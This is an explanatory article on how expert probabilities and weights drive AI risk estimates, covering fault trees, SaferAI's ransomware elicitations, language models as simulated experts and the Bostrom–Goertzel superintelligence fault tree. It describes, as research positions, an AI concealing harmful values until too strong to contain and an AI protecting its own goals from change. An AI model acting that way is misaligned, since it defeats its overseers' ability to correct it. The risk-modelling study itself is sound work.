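# How sensitive AI risk estimates are to the probabilities and weights that experts assign

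## How expert judgments enter an AI risk model

A risk model breaks a harm into the events or factors that produce it and combines their estimated values into an overall risk. AI risk models do this for harms involving AI systems, from a cyberattack that criminals mount with an AI model's help to the loss of human control over a highly capable system. Companies and regulators can use these models to look for the step of an attack that a safeguard should block, or to compare the overall risk with a limit they have set. But most of the numbers in the models are experts' judgments, and experts disagree. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when those judgments change.

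### Why the numbers come from people

Where accidents are common, analysts can estimate probabilities from past accidents. Flood modellers, for instance, can check their predictions against past floods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that AI risk modellers have no such check. The catastrophes their models describe have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented.

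Several databases collect smaller incidents, but these records help less than one might expect. Organisations report selectively, and an entry may record an attack without describing the tools used. Portals that track software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to grow because attacks without AI, the natural baseline, become harder to find as attackers use AI routinely.

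Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, considered AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, so they used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. A benchmark score shows that a capability exists, but not how likely a criminal group is to succeed with it. The researchers therefore asked experts how likely a group with full access to a language model would be to complete a given step of an attack if a particular task were the hardest the model could solve. The experts' answers are judgments, even though a measured score prompted them. Judgment also enters earlier, when someone decides which steps the risk model should include.

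### Trees, networks and an invented attack

In an invented example, a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computer network and hold its records to ransom. The group can get in through an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password (probability 0.3) or through an unrepaired flaw in a server (0.2). Once inside, it must spread malicious software before the staff notice (0.5). The hospital loses its records only if its backup copies then fail (0.4).

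An event tree starts from an initiating event, here the start of the attack, and branches forward in time according to whether each later step succeeds or fails. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Logic gates join these causes, with an AND gate where the outcome needs every cause and an OR gate where any one is enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts often use the two together, with an event tree for the sequence of an accident and fault trees for the safety systems that might stop it.

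Each gate has its arithmetic. For an AND gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, taking each one on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

For an OR gate with independent routes, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each route *fails* and subtracts the product from one:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

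In the hospital example, entry is an OR gate, so its probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The AND rule then multiplies this by the probabilities of the other two steps, which gives 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.088, or a little under 9% per attempt.

The order of these operations matters. Computing the whole email path (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06) and the whole server path (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04) first, then combining them with the OR rule, gives about 0.098. This is too high because it counts two independent attempts at spreading the software and at defeating the backups, when the group has only one attempt at each. Murray and colleagues therefore directly compute the steps that several paths share, instead of combining path totals.

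A more serious difficulty is that steps may succeed or fail together. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of variables and their direct dependencies, with a table for each variable that lists its probabilities under every combination of the variables that influence it. Suppose that half of all attacking groups are skilled, and that skill affects three of the steps:

| Step | Skilled group | Unskilled group | Average |
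|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by email | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Entry by server flaw | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Spreading the software | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Failure of the backups | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The averages are the same as before, but the risk is now about 0.114 instead of 0.088. Entry becomes slightly less likely overall (0.41), because most groups that could use one route could also use the other. But more than four in five of the groups that get in are skilled, so the probability of spreading the software, *given entry*, is 0.69. The AND rule requires this conditional probability, so an expert who answers 0.5 with the average group in mind has answered a different question.

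Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling these dependencies requires more expert judgments for each link between parameters, and ten parameters form 45 pairs.

### Probabilities, branch weights and expert weights

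The simpler version of the hospital model, which gives 0.088, is enough to distinguish three easily confused numbers, all between zero and one.

A *branch probability* is the probability that a given step leads to a particular outcome. For example, the 0.5 for spreading the software means that such groups would succeed half the time if they kept trying.

Now suppose that this 0.5 is an average of two opposing views. Some specialists think that an AI model which helps intruders escape detection in laboratory tests will do the same on a live network, in which case spreading succeeds 70% of the time. Others think that the skill will not carry over, in which case spreading succeeds 30% of the time. The analyst cannot decide between them, so gives each assumption a *branch weight* of 0.5 and arrives at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The weight is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because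 on this simple picture the skill carries over either in every attack or in none.

The 0.4 probability that the backups fail combines two experts' estimates. One expert estimated 0.6 and the other 0.2, and the analyst gave each an *expert weight* of one half. If the analyst instead gave the first expert a weight of three quarters, the combined probability would be 0.5 and the overall risk would rise from 0.088 to 0.11, even though neither the experts' estimates nor the hospital's backups had changed. Equal weights are also a choice, and they are common. Murray and colleagues, for example, draw their experts with equal chance when they combine the estimates.

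The distinction matters in practice because different evidence bears on each number. Trial attacks on comparable networks would inform the branch probability. A study comparing laboratory with live performance would shift the branch weight, and an expert's record on earlier questions might justify changing her expert weight.

Published models do not always distinguish between probabilities, branch weights and expert weights. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) studied a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two writers on AI that would far exceed human abilities. Bostrom holds that an AI with harmful values might conceal them until it was too strong to stop, while Goertzel expects it to reveal them first. The paper uses separate symbols for probabilities (P) and weights (W). The probability that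 containment of the AI fails is 0.6 on Bostrom's position and 0.5 on Goertzel's, and the positions have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The authors describe W as belief in a position, which makes it a branch weight, but they also write of giving full weight to one of the two experts, which makes it an expert weight.

Confusing expert weights with branch weights is harmless when one expert defends each position, but not when three experts defend one position and one defends the other. Equal expert weights then give the first position a branch weight of 0.75, though the number of experts on each side may be poor evidence of which position is true.

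### Ignorance and chance

Branch weights and expert weights express *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge. Chance uncertainty, which risk analysts call "aleatory", is variation from one occasion to the next that would remain even with complete knowledge. For example, an analyst who knew that the hospital's risk was exactly 0.088 still could not say whether the next attack would succeed.

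If the AI model's laboratory skill carries over to live networks, the risk per attempt is about 0.123; if it does not, the risk is about 0.053. The gap widens over ten independent attempts, where the probability of at least one success is 73% in the first case and 42% in the second. Repeated attempts do not average out the disagreement, because the skill carries over in all of them or in none, though research might settle which is true.

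A large part of the uncertainty about AI risk is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance rather than chance. Touzet and colleagues trace it to missing historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the systems, and the way developers make them. An optimisation procedure fits billions of internal values to data, and no engineer has a blueprint of the result. Touzet and colleagues also recommend showing the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using a scheme that Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. A single curve giving the probability of each level of loss merges ignorance with chance. At the scheme's highest level, the analyst draws a family of curves, and the distance between them shows how much the experts or other sources disagree.

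*Uncertainty analysis* measures how uncertain the result is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. If the probability of entry by email is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the probability of backup failure is between 0.2 and 0.6, the hospital's risk is between 0.036 and 0.156. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how the result depends on each input or assumption. Varying only the email probability across its range moves the risk from 0.072 to 0.104, while varying only the backup probability moves it from 0.044 to 0.132. An analyst who can investigate only one of them should therefore probably choose the backups.

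### What it means for a conclusion to hold

In a risk estimate of 0.044 to 0.132, the top of the range is three times the bottom. Whether that spread matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Analysts may want the number itself, the ranking of one risk against another, or the action that the estimates favour, and any of these can be reliable when the others are not.

Suppose the hospital also fears the theft of patient data, and that a group that has entered the network succeeds in this with probability 0.06. The risk of theft is then 0.44 × 0.06, or about 0.026. The ransom attack remains more likely than theft across the whole range of the backup figure, even though its probability changes. The probability of entry cannot change this ranking, because it multiplies both risks equally. But if a thief inside the network succeeds with probability 0.15, theft becomes more likely than the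 ransom attack when the backup figure drops below 0.3. Even then, the hospital's best action may stay the same, for example if closing off the entry routes is the cheapest defence against both threats.

The decision can also change when the risk estimate barely does. If the hospital's rule is to act whenever the risk exceeds 0.09, raising the email figure from 0.30 to 0.33 triggers action, because the risk rises from 0.088 to 0.093.

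Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank the same safeguard as most valuable. That agreement may matter more than accuracy for choosing among safeguards, but it would be of little use to a regulator enforcing a numerical limit. Jackson and colleagues also warn that in some cases the conclusions themselves may shift significantly across plausible values of the inputs.

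### From reactors to AI systems

The method comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The approach gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors compounded one another. It also spread to the aerospace and chemical industries.

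In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree with six main conditions, all necessary for the catastrophe. They left out the probabilities because many were too uncertain to quantify without much further research. Baum and colleagues put illustrative numbers on the same tree and knew of no earlier attempt to model expert disagreement about superintelligence in this way. Murray and colleagues have since developed a full procedure for modelling AI risk and tried it on cyberattacks.

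Nuclear analysts also use expert judgment, but they can compare it with operating histories and component tests. They can also list most possible failures, because a pump or a valve has a defined function. A language model has no fixed function, so people use it in ways its developers did not foresee, and its errors can look like sound answers. Fault trees can include a "leak" term for causes that the analyst has not modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not captured every path. Estimates of AI risk also go out of date, because a new release can change what attackers are able to do, and defenders change their habits in response.

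As a result, experts have to estimate more quantities with less evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate against. Experts lack such data for many steps of an AI risk model.

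## Setting plausible ranges for each judgment

A sensitivity analysis varies each input across a range, so its result depends on the range the analyst chooses. In the hospital example, moving the probability of backup failure from 0.2 to 0.6 changed the risk more than moving the email probability did. If the range for backup failure had been 0.35 to 0.45, the risk would have moved only from 0.077 to 0.099, and the email probability would have seemed more important. Because there are few records to base the ranges on, analysts ask experts for a range as well as an estimate, and then look for signs that the experts have set the range badly.

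### Four questions and two rounds

SaferAI, the research organisation that developed the procedure of Murray and colleagues, collects its ranges with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, learn what the others answered, and then estimate again.

In the first stage, each expert studies the risk model and gives four answers for every input: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts also write down their reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the inputs on which they disagree most, so that they can share evidence and discover whether anyone misread a question. The experts don't need to reach agreement. After the discussion they answer the questions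 again, and SaferAI combines these second answers.

Many surveys fix the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a 90% interval. In the IDEA protocol, experts choose an interval first and then state how confident they are in it. Its designers chose this order to reduce overconfidence.

The interval expresses only epistemic uncertainty. An expert who answers "20% to 90%" for a step of an attack means that the average success rate across all such attacks could be anywhere in that range.

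The procedure takes a lot of work. SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack on a small company has ten inputs, and experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 sets of answers per round. To save time, SaferAI does not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI can add little there.

### From an answer to a distribution

A simulation needs to know how plausible each value within the range is, so the analyst fits a curve to the expert's answers. For probabilities SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. When both are greater than 1, the curve has a single peak:

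peak = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

mean = α / (α + β)

SaferAI treats an expert's best guess as the peak of the distribution, because experts asked for a single number tend to give the most likely value rather than the average.

One of its estimates concerns "execution", the step at which a ransomware group runs its own code on the company's computers. The best guess is 50%, with a 90% interval from 20% (the 5th percentile) to 90% (the 95th). A curve with two parameters usually cannot match all three numbers.

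If the analyst fixes the peak at 50%, the curve must be symmetrical, and the closest fit has α and β both at about 2.23. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 15% and 85%, and its mean is 50%. If the analyst matches the two bounds instead, α is about 2.46 and β about 1.86, which moves the peak to 63% and the mean to 57%. Because the model multiplies this probability by the others, the second fit makes the average risk about 14% higher, although the expert's answer is the same.

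The answer to the fourth question also affects the curve. If the expert were only 70% confident in the same interval, the closest symmetrical curve would be a flat line, meaning every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible.

Quantities such as the number of attacks have no natural upper limit, so SaferAI uses a PERT distribution for them. This is a Beta curve stretched between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, with its peak at *m* and a mean of

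(a + 4m + b) / 6

In an invented example, an expert's best guess is that a criminal group makes 300 attempts a year, with a 90% interval from 161 to 626. The fitting program searches for the limits *a* and *b*, both outside that interval, that reproduce it. Here they are 100 and 900, and the mean is about 367. The mean is higher than the best guess because the expert's range extends further above that guess than below it.

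### How nine experts used their ranges

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) put the ransomware questions to cybersecurity specialists. Nine of the 43 approached took part. Forecasters with strong track records led the discussion between the two rounds.

The researchers checked whether experts gave wider intervals when they disagreed with the group, because the true values are unknown and they could not count how often the intervals contained them. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it, and might be expected to give a wider interval. For each expert, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which they called "coherence to consensus", between the width of the intervals and the distance of the best guesses from the group's mean. A score near 1 means that the expert was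 least certain where she differed most from the others, and a score near 0 means that her certainty was unrelated to how much she differed.

The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so different experts probably meant different things by the same stated confidence. A low score does not prove that an expert is overconfident, since she may have good reason to think the group is wrong. Murray and colleagues also point out that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

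The experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage) than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may reflect real uncertainty about what advanced AI would do for criminals. But the researchers acknowledge that it may also arise because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds half the time without AI, AI can at most double its success rate, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold.

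The model multiplies its inputs, so a range's effect on the risk depends on the ratio between its ends. Raising a probability from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the risk tenfold, and so does raising the number of attackers from 20 to 200, even though the second range looks wider.

### Checking whether a range is plausible

Some mistakes are visible even when the true value is unknown. One of the nine experts seems to have ignored the baseline, SaferAI's estimate for attackers without AI, and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

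SaferAI builds its baselines from past attacks, incident reports and industry statistics, then asks a specialist to review them. A range that excludes the baseline needs an explanation, such as a reason to think that AI would make attackers worse at that step. The baselines are uncertain, though, because criminals reveal little about failed attacks, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing the failures. SaferAI attached the warning "source material is weak" to several of its estimates, including the one for execution.

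An analyst can also check whether an expert's estimates obey the rules of probability. Suppose an expert on the hospital attack gives a probability of 0.44 that the group gets in and 0.5 that it spreads the software once inside. The probability that it does both must then be 0.22. If she separately estimates that probability at 0.35, at least one of her three figures is wrong, because 0.35 would require the software to spread after about 80% of entries. The analyst can't tell from this which figure to change, but can ask the expert to reconcile them.

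Estimates should also move in the right direction when the circumstances change. For example, the estimated chance of a successful attack should rise with the attacker's skill and fall as the target's defenses improve. SaferAI ran this check on the language models it uses as simulated experts, and their estimates moved as expected. The check can catch an estimator who ignores the scenario, but not one whose estimates are too high by the same amount in every scenario.

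Comparing separate groups of experts can reveal more. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which two groups received the same information about one step, the creation of malicious software. The researchers told the experts to assume that criminals succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then asked the experts to estimate the success rate when criminals use language models that can solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

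On the fourth of five puzzles, the three experts who answered in Group A began at 40%, 55% and 60%, and after discussion their estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in Group B began at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%. Discussion narrowed the range within each group, but the groups ended about 25 percentage points apart.

The groups' reasons explain the gap. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malicious software has to deal with many connected problems. A range based on either group alone would have left out the other's view. Murray and colleagues had too few participants to draw statistical conclusions, but their result is a good reason not to treat agreement within one panel as evidence that its range is wide enough.

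### Three false estimates and one reviewer

SaferAI also tested whether its review process catches errors. Murray and colleagues took 12 probabilities from a ransomware model, falsified three, rewrote the supporting reasons to match, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity specialist. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values.

| Step | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
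|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, each time arguing for a value closer to the original. This is too little evidence for Murray and colleagues' conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. A reviewer who recognised only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The warning had also told him to look for mistakes, and the published record does not include his comments on the nine genuine estimates. If he objected to most of those too, his three correct objections do little to show that he can tell errors from genuine estimates.

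The false values were also 20 to 65 percentage points away from the originals, so the test doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch smaller errors. Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer agreed with SaferAI, and both could be wrong. In ordinary reviews, the reviewer sees a finished model with no warning that it contains false values, and SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that this may bias his judgment towards their figures.

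### Overconfidence and wider intervals

In fields where the truth can be checked, experts' intervals tend to be too narrow. This is true even in physics, where researchers measure carefully and report their margins of error. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with the values physicists later accepted. The later values fell outside the reported margins considerably more often than they should have.

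The four-question format reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) used the format with specialists in public health and ecology, who estimated disease rates and the sizes of animal populations. They adjusted all the intervals to a confidence level of 80%, but on average the intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time, which was still better than in earlier studies. It is unknown whether cybersecurity experts do as well when they estimate the effects of future AI.

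Analysts usually adjust an expert's interval by stretching it in proportion to the confidence level they want. If an expert is 60% confident in a range of 0.3 to 0.5 around a best guess of 0.4, and the analyst wants a 90% interval, each side grows by half, giving 0.25 to 0.55. This assumes the expert's stated confidence is accurate. An analyst who suspects overconfidence has to stretch the interval further and, without outcomes to check against, has to judge how much further.

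The effect of widening a range depends on the input. Stretching the range for attempts per year by 40% on each side, from 161–626 to about 106–756, raises the mean from 367 to 393, because the best guess stays at 300 while the range grows more upwards than downwards. In the hospital model, widening the backup range evenly from 0.2–0.6 to 0.1–0.7 leaves the mean risk at 0.088 but spreads the extremes to 0.022 and 0.154.

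At the lower extreme, the ransom attack becomes less likely than the theft of patient data, which has a probability of about 0.026, so the ranking that held across the original range no longer holds. Very wide intervals protect against false certainty, but widening them without evidence can hide conclusions that the evidence supports.

### Language models as simulated experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to use language models in place of experts. SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine cyberattack models. For the other eight, it gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five written personas, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and collected one round of estimates from each. In its published prompt, SaferAI tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past.

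Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% off, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed less with one another than the humans did and expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI, where the humans were least certain.

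Narrow ranges distorted some of the results. In two of the nine models, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the AI systems of late 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the AI to mislead some attackers. But they had also replaced the lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean even where they expected little change.

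Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts more thoroughly. In their method, five personas played by a language model make separate estimates. Another instance of the model summarises their answers and arguments anonymously, and the personas estimate again. To test estimates against known answers, the researchers used three sets of hacking tasks on which others had already measured AI systems' success rates. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it, in a single round, from the remaining results and descriptions of the systems.

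With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. But the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, so Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals.

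Five personas running on one model are closer to one expert than to five, and discussion made the spread of their estimates still less informative. When the researchers repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, but by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards.

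Discussion can also spread a mistake, as it did on one question in that study. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that the average payment is $550,000. In each panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts had used $550,000. After the summary described a high outlier, the one Claude persona that had read the question as the humans did cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started close to $550,000. Widening the ranges would not have been a proper fix, because the problem was a misread question.

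### Is the method circular?

Language models learn from what experts have written, so their agreement with human experts may reflect the same opinions rather than provide independent support. The estimates also concern the abilities of language models, so a model's errors about AI could directly affect the risk figure. In SaferAI's procedure, such errors could also enter through the capability levels, because a language model ranked the difficulty of one set of tasks used to define them, although a specialist checked part of the ranking.

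Lorenz and Fritz provide partial evidence that the models were not merely recalling published scores, since the models did worse without the other systems' results. On Cybench, the set most likely to have appeared in their training data, removing those results raised the average error from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Claude. The estimates also depended on other evidence, as the correlation became negative on two of the three sets when the researchers concealed the names of the systems and tasks. In a repeat of SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

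These replies are good evidence against simple memorisation and show that the models use the information they are given, but not that they can estimate the success of real attacks. Filling a gap in a table of test scores is easier than estimating a quantity that no table covers, and estimates close to Group A's are reassuring only if Group A was right. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests cannot provide final proof, and Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

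Disagreement between language models is more useful for setting ranges than disagreement between personas. At the highest level of AI capability, the final median estimate of the number of ransomware groups was 27 with GPT-5.1, 30 among the human experts and 175 with Claude, from a baseline of 10. An analyst who consulted only one of the models would not have seen how much the models differed, no matter how many personas they used.

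## Weighting experts and rival positions

A plausible range describes one expert's uncertainty about one input. When experts hold opposing positions, the analyst must also decide how much weight to give each position. Baum and colleagues faced this choice when they combined Bostrom's and Goertzel's views in a single fault tree, and their model is small enough to recalculate by hand.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in one fault tree

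Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of the six conditions for catastrophe in the tree that Barrett and Baum drew:

- **Containment fails.** This is the dispute described earlier, over whether an AI could hide harmful values until it was too strong to stop.
- **Humans fail to give the AI safe goals.** Bostrom thinks human values are far harder to build into an AI than a simple goal such as counting grains of sand. Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most concepts, but still learnable.
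- **The AI fails to give itself safe goals.** Bostrom expects an AI to protect the goals it has, because a future version with other goals would be less likely to achieve them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, though he concedes that people today might find some of the results abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues gave each position a probability (P) and a branch weight (W):

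| Condition | P, Bostrom | P, Goertzel | W, Bostrom | W, Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Humans fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model takes a weighted average of the two probabilities for each condition and multiplies the averages:

risk = product over the conditions of (W_B × P_B + W_G × P_G)

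With the authors' weights, the three averages are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, and their product is about 0.25. Other weights give other results:

| Weights | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' | 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 | 0.26 |
| Bostrom only | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Goertzel only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied any of these probabilities. The authors inferred them from the two men's writings and chose the weights by judging the arguments. Goertzel commented on an early draft, but the "Goertzel only" estimate still reflects the authors' interpretation of his views. The authors say they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and would expect to revise them significantly.

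They also assign a probability of one to the other three conditions: that self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, that someone builds an AI which improves itself in this way, and that nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely. They don't justify these values, and they suspect that the probability of anyone building such an AI is well below one. If it were 0.2, for example, all four results would be a fifth as large, ranging from 0.02 to 0.10. Bostrom's figure would still be about five times Goertzel's, because the extra factor multiplies both.

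### Two similar totals

The authors' weights give a risk of 0.25, close to the 0.26 from equal weights, but only because two opposing effects happen to nearly cancel. The authors favour Goertzel on containment and on human-given goals, which together lowers the risk by about 22% compared with equal weights. They favour Bostrom on whether the AI will give itself safe goals, which raises it by about 25%.

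Swapping the weights on one condition at a time, so that Bostrom receives Goertzel's weight and Goertzel receives Bostrom's, removes the cancellation:

| Weights swapped | Average for that condition | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 |
| Containment | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Human-given goals | 0.55 → 0.75 | 0.35 |
| AI's own goals | 0.905 → 0.545 | 0.15 |
| All three | – | 0.24 |

The result now ranges from 0.15 to 0.35. Yet an analyst who disagreed with the authors on every point and swapped all three pairs would get 0.24, and might think the disagreement was unimportant.

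The more two experts' probabilities differ, the more their weights affect the average. Swapping the containment weights shifts 0.8 of the weight from Goertzel to Bostrom, but their probabilities differ by only 0.1, because the authors reasoned that an AI's ability to hide its values is just one influence on containment. The average therefore moves by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. For human-given goals, the swap shifts only 0.4 of the weight, but the probabilities differ by 0.5, so the average moves by 0.20.

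The reasons for a weight can go out of date. The authors favoured Goertzel on containment partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Someone who now found Bostrom's position more plausible and completely reversed the weights would raise the risk only to 0.29. To raise it much further, they would also have to reconsider the probabilities.

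### Whole experts or separate positions

The equal-weight result of 0.26 comes from averaging the two men's probabilities condition by condition. An analyst could instead calculate each man's total risk and then average the totals, which gives (0.513 + 0.10) / 2, or about 0.31. Both methods use the same probabilities and equal weights.

The results differ because averaging within each condition allows for mixtures, such as Bostrom being right about containment and Goertzel about both kinds of goals. Two positions on each of three conditions make eight combinations, and equal weights within conditions give each combination a weight of one eighth. The two combinations in which one man is right about everything average 0.31, while the six mixtures average 0.24.

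For two conditions x and y with equal weights, the gap between the methods is

average of the products − product of the averages = ¼ (x_B − x_G)(y_B − y_G)

Because Bostrom's probabilities are higher on both conditions, averaging the two experts' overall risk estimates gives a higher risk than averaging their probabilities for each condition and then multiplying. If each expert were higher on one condition, averaging the overall estimates would give the lower risk.

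Weighting within conditions assumes that Bostrom being right about one condition is no evidence that he is right about the next, while weighting whole experts assumes that one expert is right about every condition. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Bostrom's positions on human-given goals and on the AI's own goals both rest on the idea that a powerful mind can have almost any goal, so evidence for one should raise the weight on the other somewhat. But the modelers found him persuasive on one condition and unpersuasive on two, and a single weight for each expert cannot represent that difference.

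### Logic trees and the choice of panel

Earthquake analysts call such a set of weighted combinations a *logic tree*. To estimate how strongly the ground may shake at a building site, they need an equation that predicts shaking from an earthquake's size and distance. Several published equations may be suitable, and nobody knows which is right for the region, so each becomes a branch with its own weight. The analyst then runs a full hazard calculation for each complete path through the tree (Barani et al., 2007).

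According to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, a guide for users of earthquake-hazard software, Kulkarni and colleagues proposed the method in 1984, and it is now an essential part of such analyses. The paths through the Bostrom–Goertzel model, with the authors' weights, are as follows (B means that Bostrom is right and G that Goertzel is):

| Containment | Human-given goals | AI's own goals | Risk | Weight of the path |
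|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | 0.51 | 0.027 |
| B | B | G | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| B | G | B | 0.23 | 0.063 |
| B | G | G | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| G | B | B | 0.43 | 0.243 |
| G | B | G | 0.23 | 0.027 |
| G | G | B | 0.19 | 0.567 |
| G | G | G | 0.10 | 0.063 |

In the table, paths on which the risk exceeds 0.2 have a combined weight of 36% with the authors' weights and 63% with equal weights, even though the average risk is almost the same. A government that wanted to know how likely the risk was to exceed some limit would therefore get quite different answers from the two sets of weights.

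People disagree about whether to read the weights as probabilities. OpenQuake describes an intense debate since 2005 about what logic-tree weights and results mean. The weights can be probabilities only if exactly one branch at each point is true, so the branches must not overlap and must cover every possibility. Earthquake hazard specialists Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that logic trees meet these requirements in practice. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in the Bostrom–Goertzel model. They assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about each condition, but both could be wrong, or the truth could combine their positions.

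This assumption matters more than the choice of weights. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of its inputs, and Bostrom's probability is higher than Goertzel's on all three conditions, so the risk must lie between Goertzel's 0.10 and Bostrom's 0.51 whatever the weights. Those bounds depend on who is on the panel. Adding a third expert who put each probability at 0.2 would lower the bottom of the range to 0.008, and one who put each at 0.95 would raise the top to 0.86. The authors write that other plausible positions could move the result to almost any value between zero and one.

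The bounds are less secure when each expert gives higher probabilities than the other for some conditions and lower ones for others. Suppose a risk requires two conditions. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both experts put the total risk at 0.09, but averaging their probabilities for each condition and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which both would reject.

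*Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012) also found that the selection of branches mattered more than their weights. Experts weighted a preselected set of ground-motion equations and agreed on the weights in most cases. Where they disagreed, the researchers varied the weights and recalculated the hazard. The researchers could also test the equations against recorded earthquakes, which helps to exclude poor ones before weighting. AI risk analysts have no such records, and the weights still matter a great deal when a panel contains only two positions as far apart as Bostrom's and Goertzel's.

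### Averaging probabilities or odds

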